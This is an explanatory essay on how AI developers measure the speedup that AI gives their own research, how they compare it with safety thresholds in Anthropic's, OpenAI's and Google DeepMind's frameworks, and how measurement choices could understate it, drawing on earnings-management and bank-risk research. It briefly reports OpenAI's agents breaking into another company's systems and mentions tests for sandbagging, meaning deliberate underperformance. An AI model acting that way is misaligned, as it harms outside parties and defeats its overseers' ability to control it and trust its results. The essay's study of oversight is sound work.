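# Measurement discretion and the understatement of AI research acceleration

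## The figures developers report and the thresholds they are compared with

AI research acceleration is the speedup in AI research and development that comes from using AI in that work. The companies that build the most capable AI models have begun to publish estimates of it, and some have promised stronger precautions once the estimate passes a set level. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set its level at a doubling of the pace of progress. In August 2026 it published an estimate that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Anthropic also chose which abilities to count, which earlier years to compare with, and how much of the speedup to credit to AI rather than to extra staff or chips.

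Measurement discretion is the freedom to choose among defensible ways of measuring the same thing, and every developer that reports on its own research has some. What a developer counts and the exact wording of its own thresholds determine how much it can change a figure this way, and whether it can keep the figure below a warning level without saying anything false.

### How AI takes part in AI research

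Research on AI models runs in a loop. Researchers think of a change, such as a new internal design for the model or a different mix of training text, and write code to test it on a small model. The experiment takes hours or weeks and uses chips that other experiments also need. Ideas that work at this scale go into a large training run, which produces the next model. Anthropic has sometimes called such improvements "compute multipliers", because each lets a developer get more ability out of the same computing power. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, treats a model's overall capability as the product of these multipliers and the computing power used in training.

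Developers use AI in much of this loop, most visibly in coding. Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merges into its own codebase, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, a company figure that Kwa (2026), also of METR, has analysed. OpenAI says its AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, do three days' work for every day its human researchers work, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. An agent can write an experiment, launch it, repair it when it crashes and summarise the result, but it can do less to shorten the wait for chips.

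Anthropic's threshold concerns the acceleration factor, which none of these numbers measures. The factor is the current rate of capability progress divided by the rate in a chosen earlier baseline period. Code counts and agent-days bear on researcher uplift, which is how many times more work a researcher gets done with AI than without it. Even inferring uplift from code counts takes assumptions. Kwa concluded that eight times the code implies an uplift above two from coding agents alone, provided that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Inferring acceleration from uplift is harder still because labour is only one input to research, so a company can truthfully report eight times the code and an acceleration factor below two.

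A developer needs a scale to report a rate of progress. A capability index gives each model one score, which analysts estimate statistically from its results on many tests, so progress can be measured in points per year. Anthropic uses AECI, its own version of an index from the research group Epoch AI. The scores depend on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability in a test through better prompts, tools, extra computing or further training. A warning threshold is the level of capability or acceleration at which a developer has said it will reassess the risk or add safeguards.

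### Anthropic: twice the pace

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, includes a threshold called "Automated R&D in key domains". The current wording, in version 3.4, dates from July 8, 2026. Anthropic will treat the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five, or if there is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research.

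The second case requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities. The rate must be double both what the company would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it saw without them over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that a substantial part of the doubling comes from automation, rather than from more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity, so that a continued trend would probably bring still greater acceleration.

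A footnote in the policy gives an example of what "double" means. If computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in an ordinary year, the combined gain is 9. Two such years give a gain of 81, so a developer that achieved 81 in one year would have doubled its rate of progress. Anthropic warns that this "is not the same idea" as doubling researchers' productivity, and the example shows why. If computing power still only triples in that year, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic gains. Cotra puts the required speedup in algorithms at roughly two to three times. In a simple economic model where labour and experiment computing matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so that speedup takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra's guess for late 2026 is nearer ten times the labour, because researchers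 would have used up the easier ideas by then.

The pace must double against both baselines, so the higher one determines whether the threshold is crossed. For example, if the expected pace without AI were 10 index points a year and the best observed stretch were 12, a current pace of 22 would be 2.2 times the first but only 1.8 times the second, and the threshold would not be crossed. Anthropic added another limit in July. If overall progress is steady or slowing, the threshold is not met, even if the company estimates that progress is dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools. If a developer's pace held level but would have halved without AI, its acceleration factor would be one. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should catch the onset of runaway self-improvement, and a level trend is weak evidence of that. The choice is reasonable, but it leaves a great deal of the work AI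 did out of the count.

The attribution test, by contrast, makes the threshold easier to meet, because Anthropic has to show only that AI plausibly caused the doubling. The words "or expect" also let the company act on a forecast, which it did within months. On November 10, 2026, in an amendment to the prospectus for its share offering, it disclosed that it now considered the threshold met. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and on its general pace, not on anything it had seen in current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares this disclosure with the company's report of a day earlier on Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, which Anthropic judged, with uncertainty, not to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible, since the report concerns a single model and the disclosure concerns the direction of the whole programme.

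Crossing the line does not by itself halt anything. Anthropic lists what it plans to do at that point:

- complete ambitious "moonshot" research projects on security;
- keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development work, watching for misconduct by staff and by AI systems;
- assess its models' alignment systematically, including by examining their internal workings;
- get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them;
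- publish its findings, subject to review by at least one disinterested outside party.

Anthropic began some of this work without waiting for the threshold, announcing in April 2026 that it had launched the security projects. The more demanding measures are in a separate column of recommendations for the whole industry. They include security against the strongest attackers not bound by a comparable safety regime, controls that even the chief executive could not bypass, and a strong argument that the models have not acquired dangerous goals. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

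Two firmer obligations depend on the determination. If a model is past the threshold and the public risk report omits information that matters for judging the risk, Anthropic must give an external reviewer the full report. If Anthropic has such a model or is about to have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it has committed to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It would end the delay if it no longer believed it had a significant lead.

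Anthropic itself decides whether any of this applies. Its own specialists draft a risk report every three to six months, in which they must discuss whether the company has crossed the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff in charge of the policy, make the final determination. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a say in choosing the board, receive the decision afterwards. Their approval is necessary only when the case for going ahead leans heavily on the argument that rivals would pose the same risks anyway. The trust can, however, demand an external review at any time, and it approves the choice of reviewer. As to evidence, Anthropic prescribes no test and no index, and writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will settle the matter. So the review that would check the company's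 reading of its own pace becomes compulsory only after the company has read that pace as a doubling. (It invited METR in before then, by choice.)

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for what the company calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches High when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical when it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or when it produces a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

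OpenAI's High threshold is therefore defined by researcher uplift, and the second form of its Critical threshold by a fivefold acceleration. A developer working at three times its 2024 pace would be well past a doubling but well short of that fivefold mark. The reported three agent-days per researcher-day do not by themselves show that the High threshold has been met, even though it requires the equivalent of only one assistant per researcher. Agent-days count work done, and someone still has to judge whether that work is what a very capable engineer would have produced.

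OpenAI's levels carry more commitments on paper than Anthropic's. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At Critical, it requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. For self-improvement, it also commits to halting development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. OpenAI has since had to work out what Critical means in practice for another kind of risk. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) presents the first model the company has placed at that level, for its ability to find and exploit security flaws, and describes the stronger safeguards under which the model would be released.

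The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards. The company's leadership then decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The evidence consists of automated tests and, where those leave doubt, closer study by experts. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique of the framework, notes that the published safety documentation for the model GPT-5.5 describes outside tests for biological and cyber risks and for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, but none for self-improvement. This was the only category without an outside check, and it is the one closest to the company's own research plans.

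These terms may not last. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August OpenAI was rewriting the framework, after its agents broke into another company's systems.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sets out "critical capability levels" in its *Frontier Safety Framework*, whose third version appeared in September 2025. One level covers models whose use has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. Another covers models that could do all the work of any Google team engaged in improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. The first is the closest to Anthropic's doubling threshold, but it gives no number, and Google DeepMind does not define "substantially" or specify the historical period. The company runs early-warning tests meant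 to flag a model before it reaches a level. For a model that has reached one, it calls for tighter security and a safety case, which is a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must find that argument adequate before release, and for the research levels Google DeepMind extends the review to large-scale use inside the company.

### Motives in both directions, and what counts as understatement

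Developers have reasons to want both low and high figures, so their motives alone don't show the direction of an error. A low figure can help a developer avoid safeguards, which take time and money. Constantin puts the extra computing for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent, and a delay in a close race could be more expensive. A high figure also draws attention from legislators, who already rely on what the companies write. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. But a high figure can also appeal to investors and recruits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as making AI that improves AI the core business plan, and OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* includes an automated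 AI researcher in the first of the company's main goals. For such firms, a large speedup is good news about the product. Some people inside them also want to raise the alarm. The Anthropic publication that disclosed the 80 percent figure argued, as Tom's Hardware noted, for keeping open the option to slow or pause development, and OpenAI's chief scientist publicly expressed hope for a slowdown as the company laid out its progress.

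A developer understates its acceleration when it reports a lower figure than a neutral analyst would give on the same evidence, whether or not anyone meant the figure to be low. For example, a team might choose its baseline years because their records are the most complete. If those years included an unusual burst of progress, the reported acceleration would be too low even though the team acted in good faith.

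A reported figure understates acceleration only if it is lower than the developer's own data supported at the time. Anthropic told investors that it had "in the past not identified" a significant acceleration until after it had happened, an admission that Zinner traced through successive drafts of the prospectus. This was a forecasting error, because benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced the models is over, and a neutral analyst with the same scores would also have missed the acceleration. Outsiders can seldom compare a reported figure with the developer's data, but METR came close in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic let it see the private version of its August report. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators judged it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold in July. METR's *Independent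 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes the broader inquiry behind that judgement, but readers could not retrace it because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

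## Discretionary accruals and how far the comparison holds

Investors are in a similar position to readers of Anthropic's redacted evidence. They see a company's profit, which depends partly on its managers' estimates, but they seldom see what the managers based those estimates on. Accounting researchers have spent decades trying to infer from published accounts how much of a profit comes from judgement. Their best-known methods detect only large distortions, even though profits have several safeguards that speedup figures lack.

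### Profit, cash and accruals

When a customer receives goods in December and pays in February, a company counts the sale toward its December profit. Accruals are profit minus the cash that operations bring in. Many accruals require little judgment, because the customer has received the goods and owes an agreed price. But some customers never pay, and the company has to deduct the expected loss before it knows which ones.

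Suppose a company sells goods for $100 million, pays $94 million in costs and ends the year with customers still owing it $30 million. The credit manager expects customers to default on 3 percent of that, as they did in earlier years. The finance director expects 10 percent, because a recession has begun. Both estimates are honest. Defaults the following year come to $2 million.

| $ million | Credit manager (3 percent) | Finance director (10 percent) |
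|---|---|---|
| Sales | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Costs | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| Expected defaults | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| **Profit in the first year** | **5.1** | **3.0** |
| Cash flow in the first year | −24.0 | −24.0 |
| Accruals in the first year | 29.1 | 27.0 |
| Correction in the second year | −1.1 | +1.0 |
| Total profit on these sales | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The credit manager's estimate makes the first year's profit 70 percent higher, with the same sales and cash. Once customers have paid or defaulted, the company corrects its books, and total profit comes to $4 million either way.

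Discretionary accruals are the part of reported profit that comes from managers' estimates and that the firm's ordinary business does not explain. Managers can use this discretion without abusing it. Healy and Wahlen call the abuse earnings management, and their widely used definition comes from a 1999 review of the research that Anderson summarises. Under that definition, managers "use judgment in financial reporting and in structuring transactions" to alter the accounts, either to mislead people about the firm's performance or to influence contracts that depend on the reported numbers. Their motives include lower regulatory costs, which is the closest match to a developer that wants to avoid extra safeguards. The definition requires one of these purposes, so neither person in the example managed earnings, but a speedup figure can be understated without any such purpose.

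Discretion can also make accounts more informative. The finance director may know that a large customer is about to fail, and a fixed 3 percent rule would keep that knowledge out of the profit figure. The textbook chapter *Earnings management* includes an alternative view of the practice, in which managers use their choices to reveal private information to investors. AI developers also have private knowledge, such as when a test has stopped registering improvement. Staff who notice this ought to be able to replace the test, but a rule that froze the tests for several years would prevent it.

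### Estimating the discretionary part

Since researchers cannot see the managers' reasoning, they predict what a firm's accruals would normally have been and compare the prediction with the accounts. Jones (1991), in *Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations*, built the most influential model of this kind to study companies with a reason to report low profits. They were American firms that stood to gain from government protection against imports, and their case was stronger if they looked injured. For each firm, Jones fitted a regression to earlier years:

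TAₜ / Aₜ₋₁ = α₁ (1 / Aₜ₋₁) + α₂ (ΔREVₜ / Aₜ₋₁) + α₃ (PPEₜ / Aₜ₋₁) + εₜ

TA is total accruals in year t, ΔREV is the change in revenue since the year before, and PPE is property, plant and equipment. Dividing by A, total assets a year earlier, puts large and small amounts on one scale. Growing sales usually leave more bills unpaid, which raises accruals. The yearly charge for wear on buildings and machines lowers profit without using cash. With the coefficients from the earlier years, the model predicts normal accruals for the year under suspicion. Jones treated the residual, the gap between actual and predicted accruals, as discretionary, and found that it lowered the firms' profits during the investigations.

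Roychowdhury (2006), in *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, estimated a version of the model across companies in the same industry and year, for 1987 to 2001. On the average coefficients, a firm with $100 million in assets, half of it in property and equipment, would have accruals of about −$5.5 million in a year when revenue grew by $20 million. If the firm reported accruals of −$3.5 million, its estimated discretionary accruals would be +$2 million. However, the variables explained only 28 percent of the variation in accruals. The rest includes the effects of ordinary influences that the model omits, as well as any slanting of the figures by managers.

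Managers can distort revenue as well, for example by booking doubtful sales on credit. The original model then counts the resulting accruals as normal, because revenue has gone up. Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney (1995), in *Detecting Earnings Management*, tested a modified version that subtracts the growth in customers' unpaid bills, ΔREC, from the growth in revenue:

NDAₜ = α₁ (1 / Aₜ₋₁) + α₂ ((ΔREVₜ − ΔRECₜ) / Aₜ₋₁) + α₃ (PPEₜ / Aₜ₋₁)

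NDA is normal, or non-discretionary, accruals as a share of assets. The modification has its own drawback, since it makes any growth in credit sales look suspicious, including growth from good customers.

Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney also measured how often such models detect manipulation. They took 1,000 random firm-years (one company's accounts for one year), added a known amount of false accruals to each and counted how many the tests flagged. The tests had low power for manipulation of a plausible size, between 1 and 5 percent of assets, meaning that they usually missed it. A replication in *Earnings management* found that power was generally well under 50 percent for anything below 10 percent of assets. The replication also flagged too many untouched accounts. At a setting that should flag 5 percent of them in each direction, the Jones model flagged 9.4 percent as too low and 7.8 percent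 as too high, possibly because the replication used a simplified calculation of the margin of error.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Bausch and Lomb, which makes contact lenses, had overstated its 1993 profit by at least $17.6 million, or 11 percent. Jones models measure accruals relative to total assets, and the company had assets of about $2.5 billion, so the overstatement was only 0.7 percent on that scale. An overstatement that small can go unnoticed, so if a Jones model finds nothing unusual, that is very weak evidence that managers did not change profit by a tenth.

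Researchers are better at detecting earnings management when they know whether managers want to raise or lower reported earnings. In *Earnings Management During Antidumping Investigations in Europe*, Godsell, Welker and Zhang tested a European version of Jones's setting and found that current methods could detect earnings management there. They also found less understatement at companies raising money from shareholders or lenders. According to Smith School of Business' *Telling a Tale for a Tariff*, private firms managed their earnings more than public ones, which had a share price to protect. Anthropic was preparing a share offering when it told investors that it considered its threshold met. The European pattern suggests that a company in that position would understate less, but one disclosure is weak evidence that the pattern applies to reports of AI research acceleration.

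Analysts could in principle build a Jones model for speedup by predicting a developer's reported figure from its staff numbers, computing power and public test scores, and treating the remainder as judgement. But they have almost no data to fit it to. Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney required at least ten earlier years of accounts for each firm. Anthropic would take between two and a half and five years to publish ten risk reports, and its tests and definitions would change in the meantime. Collins, Pungaliya and Vijh also show that Jones-type models misclassify the accruals that growth naturally brings as discretionary, which is a problem here because few companies have grown as fast as AI developers.

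### Estimates, operations and fraud

A manager who wants to report a different profit can choose another estimate, run the business differently, or lie. Setting aside too little for customers who will not pay is an example of the first. The equivalent for a speedup figure is choosing among defensible methods, such as which earlier years to use as the baseline or how to average the staff's survey answers. This is pure measurement discretion, because the choice changes the figure but not the research.

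A company can also change its reported profit by running the business differently, which changes the facts behind the figure. Roychowdhury calls this real activities manipulation, and defines it as a departure from normal practice meant to make people believe that the firm reached its targets in the ordinary course of business. Overproduction is the least obvious method. Suppose a factory has $10 million in fixed costs and makes and sells a million units, so each unit carries $10 of those costs. If it makes 1.25 million units and still sells a million, each carries $8. The company charges $8 million against this year's sales and records the other $2 million as part of the value of its unsold inventory. Reported profit rises by $2 million (before storage costs), although the company has spent more cash.

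To look for such behaviour, Roychowdhury examined 21,758 firm-years and picked out the 503 in which profit was between zero and 0.5 percent of assets, because results tend to bunch just above zero. Compared with the rest, these firms had operating cash flow that was lower by 2.0 percent of assets than their sales would predict. Their production costs were higher by 5.0 percent of assets, and their spending on research, advertising and administration was lower by 5.9 percent. Strong and weak companies differ in many ways, though, and when the comparison included only firms with profits or losses near zero, the gap shrank to 2.8 percent for production costs and 1.8 percent for spending. The remaining gaps are hard to attribute to bad business conditions, because production costs were most abnormal at firms that had narrowly avoided a loss, more so than at firms that had made one.

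A developer could do something similar by postponing a training run until after the reporting date, or by moving its AI agents from research to customer products for a quarter. Every number in its report could then be accurate, and a reviewer who checked only the calculation would find nothing wrong. Unlike the factory's overproduction, which benefits nobody, a real slowdown in research to stay below a warning threshold would serve part of the threshold's purpose, though delaying a run by two weeks would not.

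Lying is easier to define, but it can begin with an ordinary sales push. Bausch and Lomb shipped large quantities of lenses to its distributors less than two weeks before its financial year ended. *Earnings management* reports that some employees had also given distributors unauthorised rights to return the lenses, and had shipped some of them after the year had ended. The company therefore had no right to count the revenue. The equivalent for a developer would be to invent survey answers, or to state that an average covers all its models after someone has removed the strongest one. Hard selling is more difficult to distinguish from a good business decision, because a December discount may win customers who stay. A developer that moves its agents to customer products may likewise be responding to demand.

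### Cash, common rules, auditors and reversal

An estimate of unpaid bills can eventually be checked, because customers either pay or default. Only parts of a speedup figure can be checked this way. If a developer forecasts that its next model will reach a certain score, the model's actual score will later show whether the forecast was right. But Anthropic's threshold also depends on how fast progress would have been without significant help from AI, and nobody will ever observe that rate. If one analyst puts it at 10 index points a year and another at 13, a current pace of 24 is 2.4 times the expected rate for the first and about 1.8 times for the second.

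Accountants also share rules. In the United States, generally accepted accounting principles determine when a company may count a sale, and Bausch and Lomb broke them on this point. The principles leave some room for judgement but limit it, and they let investors compare companies. AI developers have no common rules for measuring speedup. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not even use the same baseline period, so a reader with a figure from each could not rank the three by speedup.

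Public companies must have an outside auditor, who can ask for the records behind an estimate, whereas METR saw Anthropic's private evidence because the company invited it in. Regular outside review would probably make developers more careful with their estimates, but accounting experience suggests that some of the pressure would shift to other decisions. Executives tell researchers that they are more willing to adjust operations than accruals, and Roychowdhury thinks one reason is that auditors and regulators pay less attention to pricing and production. None of the SEC actions over inflated earnings that Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney studied in 1996 arose from pricing or production decisions.

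Discretionary accruals also reverse. In the example, the credit manager's optimism reduced the second year's profit by $1.1 million, so a company that wants to keep flattering its results has to make new optimistic estimates every year. Some choices behind a speedup figure reverse in the same way. A developer that leaves its newest model out of one report will normally have to include it in the next, so the omission only delays the model's effect on the figure.

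Other choices do not reverse, and at least one can compound. Anthropic's second baseline, for example, is its fastest earlier rate without significant help from AI. Suppose that rate was 12 points a year, and the company then progresses at 16 points a year for three model generations, with AI responsible for the extra 4. If Anthropic judges that contribution to be insignificant, 16 becomes the fastest rate without significant help from AI, and the pace that counts as a doubling rises from 24 to 32 points a year. A low estimate of AI's contribution therefore makes later acceleration look smaller, whereas an accountant's low estimate raises later profit.

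### Banks that measure their own risk

Bank regulation is a closer parallel than company profits. Under the international rules known as Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate the risk of their loans. The higher the estimated risk, the more capital a bank needs, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses. Capital is expensive, so the bank has a reason to estimate the risk as low. A developer that measures its own acceleration against a warning threshold is in much the same situation.

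In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) tested how banks used this freedom. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a company could have one loan from a bank whose required capital already depended on its own estimate, and another from a bank still waiting for approval. Both banks estimated the probability that the company would default within a year. For the same company in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 percent lower than those that did not. At a typical level of risk, that reduced required capital by 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

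If the banks had used the default rates that later occurred, their loans under the new system would have required €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76 percent. The banks also charged higher interest on those loans, which suggests that they knew about the risk. Behn and colleagues found no sign that banks had simply lowered their existing estimates, which barely changed when a portfolio moved to the new system. The error was concentrated in new loans. For loans made in the year after the reform, the estimates fell short of actual defaults in 2010 by about one percentage point more than for loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to target it. They regard deliberate use of discretion as the most natural explanation but do not rule out others.

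If a developer's acceleration factor were too low by the same 22 to 29 percent, a true factor of up to about 2.6 or 2.8 would be reported as below two. This shows only that a bias of that size would matter. Banks gained from low estimates and had little to gain from high ones, but developers have reasons to want either, so their errors may not even be in the same direction. On the other hand, the banks' models had passed a supervisor's inspection, whereas no developer's method has to pass one.

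Errors were larger where banks had more discretion. In the basic version of the German system, banks estimated only the probability of default and took the other inputs from the regulator. In the advanced version they also estimated how much they would lose in a default, and the mismatch between required capital and actual losses was much larger. Similarly, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that the trading risk banks reported differed systematically with the simulation method, the holding period and the length of the data history, and that banks with little capital tended to choose less conservative methods. A speedup figure also involves several such choices.

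Trading also allows a direct check on the estimates. Each bank reports a daily loss that it should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred, so a correct model should produce about 0.63 such breaches in a quarter of 63 trading days. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) covers 497 quarterly records from large American, European and Canadian banks between 2002 and 2013. The average was 0.54 breaches, but it ranged from 0.09 before the financial crisis to 1.52 during 2007–2009. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter, so its reported risk was less reliable when it was less able to hold more capital.

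A crisis could produce the same pattern without any under-reporting, by reducing banks' capital and making their models fail at the same time. Begley and colleagues separated the two explanations using a feature of the penalty system. A bank with up to four breaches in the past year is in a "green" zone, and the fifth brings closer supervision and can raise its capital requirement. Banks just over that line had almost five times as many breaches in the following quarter as banks just under it. The quality of a risk model is unlikely to drop suddenly between the fourth breach and the fifth, but the incentive changes there. A bank over the line has already lost its green status and incurred much of the penalty, so it has less to lose from further breaches. Sizova also found under-reporting in a larger set of banks.

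Supervisors set the line between green and yellow by the number of mistakes a bank makes, and the prospect of a penalty seems to keep banks more careful when they are close to that line. Anthropic and OpenAI instead set their thresholds on the capability or acceleration itself, and neither attaches a penalty to a report that later proves too low. A comparable penalty would need frequent predictions that can be checked. A bank makes one every trading day, while Anthropic reports on its acceleration two to four times a year.

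## Different definitions of a speedup

AI developers and their readers have no agreed definition of "speedup". It can refer to the time AI saves on a single task, to researcher uplift, to the speed of algorithmic progress or to the acceleration factor for overall capability. At one company in one month, the largest of these figures can be more than five times the smallest, even when all of them are correct. By contrast, a bank and its supervisor can agree on whether a trading loss exceeded the forecast, because the loss is a sum of money.

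### Four figures for one company

The speedup on a task is the time it takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. An engineer who needs eight hours to write a script by hand and one hour with an agent has a speedup of 8 on that script. Researcher uplift covers the whole job, including the reading, planning and discussion that an agent may not shorten. The speed of algorithmic progress is the rate at which a developer learns to get more ability out of the same computing power, relative to the rate without AI's help. The acceleration factor also includes computing power, because a larger training run can produce a better model even without new ideas.

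Kwa's analysis of the code that Anthropic's staff merge shows how to get from one of these to the next. The simplest version uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics that multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a power that reflects its importance:

U = M^β

U is researcher uplift, M is the factor by which code output grew, and β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. If code output grew eightfold and researchers had spent half their time coding, U is the square root of 8, or 2.83. To convert researcher uplift into research speed, Kwa uses a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk. The rule raises labour to the power of 0.55 and computing power for experiments to the power of 0.45, so an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast.

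Suppose that algorithms and computing power used to contribute equally to progress in overall capability, that computing power keeps growing at its old rate, and that without AI the company would still be moving at its old pace. Then the acceleration factor is about 1.39, the average of 1.77 for algorithms and 1 for computing power.

| Quantity | Comparison | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup on coding tasks | Time per task without AI ÷ time with AI | 8 |
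| Researcher uplift | Work per researcher with AI ÷ work without it | 2.83 |
| Speed of algorithmic progress | Current rate of algorithmic gains ÷ rate without AI | 1.77 |
| Acceleration factor | Current rate of capability progress ÷ rate in the baseline period | 1.39 |

The company could advertise the 8 to customers and put the 1.39 in its risk report without contradicting itself. Even specialists differ on which row to use. Kwa compares the 1.77 directly with Anthropic's threshold and concludes that a doubling would take an uplift of about 3.5. But Anthropic's threshold concerns aggregate capabilities, and if those also depend on the size of training runs, an uplift of 3.5 would raise the overall pace by only about 50%.

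The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more code can replace other work, is the main unknown in converting code output to uplift. It is 1 in the Cobb-Douglas case and 0 if research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. As the elasticity rises from 0.5 to 2, Kwa's estimate of the uplift stays between 2.75 and 2.91, but the implied speedup on coding tasks falls from 23 to 4.8. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers shift most of their time away from coding, so they must write code very quickly to produce eight times as much. Two developers with the same code output and nearly the same uplift could therefore report time savings that differ by a factor of five.

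The quality of the code matters more to the uplift than the choice of formula. In an early 2025 METR trial, software developers did some randomly chosen tasks with AI and the rest without it. With AI, they wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code per task. If Anthropic's code is longer by Kwa's central figure of 1.83, an eightfold increase in code is a 4.4-fold increase after correcting for length. With that correction, a version of the model where AI helps less with high-stakes code gives a researcher uplift between 1.84 and 2.08. On the other hand, if AI also makes the rest of the job 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa settles on about 2.5 for coding agents alone. Only ten developers in the trial had tasks both with and without AI, and they used much older models, so the correction for length could be much too large or too small.

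Uplift can also mean either faster researchers or more of them. Cotra describes a tenfold uplift as if every researcher lived through ten days for each day that passes outside. Ten times as many researchers would get less done, because they would have to divide the work and wait for one another. If each doubling of a team raises its output by half, ten times the staff would do about 3.8 times the work. A developer could then describe the same help from AI as an uplift of 3.8 or as the equivalent of ten times the staff. OpenAI's count of agent-days is closer to the staff measure, which gives the larger number.

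### Work that AI does not speed up

A large saving on one kind of task can make little difference to a project because the other tasks still take as long as before. Computer engineers describe this with Amdahl's law, which gives the overall speedup when only part of a job gets faster:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Here p is the share of the original time that the improvement affects, and k is the speedup on that share. Suppose an experiment takes ten days: five to write and debug the code, three to run it on the chips and two to interpret the results. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the experiment takes 5.5 days, an overall speedup of 1.8. Instant coding would only raise the overall speedup to 2. With a tenfold gain, the work that AI speeds up must account for about 56 percent of the original time for the whole job to go twice as fast.

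The speedup depends on whether the three days on the chips count as work. A researcher can do something else while an experiment runs, so a developer might count only the seven days of labour. Those fall to 2.5 days, which gives a speedup of 2.8 rather than 1.8. Both numbers are correct, but 1.8 is the better guide to how soon the next idea can build on this one, while 2.8 is the better guide to how many projects one person can handle.

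Amdahl's law assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. But when code becomes quicker to write, they can use more of it to reduce other work, for instance by testing fifty settings automatically instead of thinking hard about which three to try. The Cobb-Douglas formula allows for this, and it gives an overall gain of 3.2 for the same tenfold gain on half the work. The choice between these two standard formulas alone can therefore move a figure from below two to above three.

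Anthropic's code count is evidence against a strict bottleneck between coding and other work. Kwa calculates that if AI could not speed up half of research, and code were useful only in fixed proportion to that half, code output could at most have doubled, but it rose eightfold. Some of the new code may be worth very little, though. Kwa's colleagues at METR now build things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another. The more of Anthropic's extra code is of this kind, the closer the true uplift is to what Amdahl's law would give. The wait for chips is a separate bottleneck that a count of lines of code doesn't measure.

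### What a doubling of overall progress requires

Cotra works in the opposite direction, from a doubling of the overall pace back to the labour it would take. The chain starts from effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. In Anthropic's 2024 definition, a model has K times the effective compute of an earlier one if it performs as well as the earlier one would with K times the training. Anthropic said the concept was fairly new and that the company might replace it.

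Since effective compute is training compute times the compute multipliers, the growth rates of the two (on a logarithmic scale) add up. If computing power contributes c to annual growth and software contributes s, the total is c + s. Suppose the total doubles while computing power keeps growing at its old rate, and call the new software rate s′:

c + s′ = 2(c + s), so s′/s = 2 + c/s

Software has to improve three times as fast if software and computing power used to contribute equally, and 2.5 times as fast if computing power contributed half as much as software. Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3 is therefore consistent with computing power having accounted for between a third and a half of past progress.

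The formula assumes that computing power keeps growing at its old rate. If software and computing power contribute equally, a developer whose computing power grew 1.5 times as fast as before would need software to progress only 2.5 times as fast, instead of three times. If growth in computing power fell to half its old rate, software would have to progress 3.5 times as fast. A chip shortage could therefore hold the acceleration factor down even while AI was speeding up research more than before.

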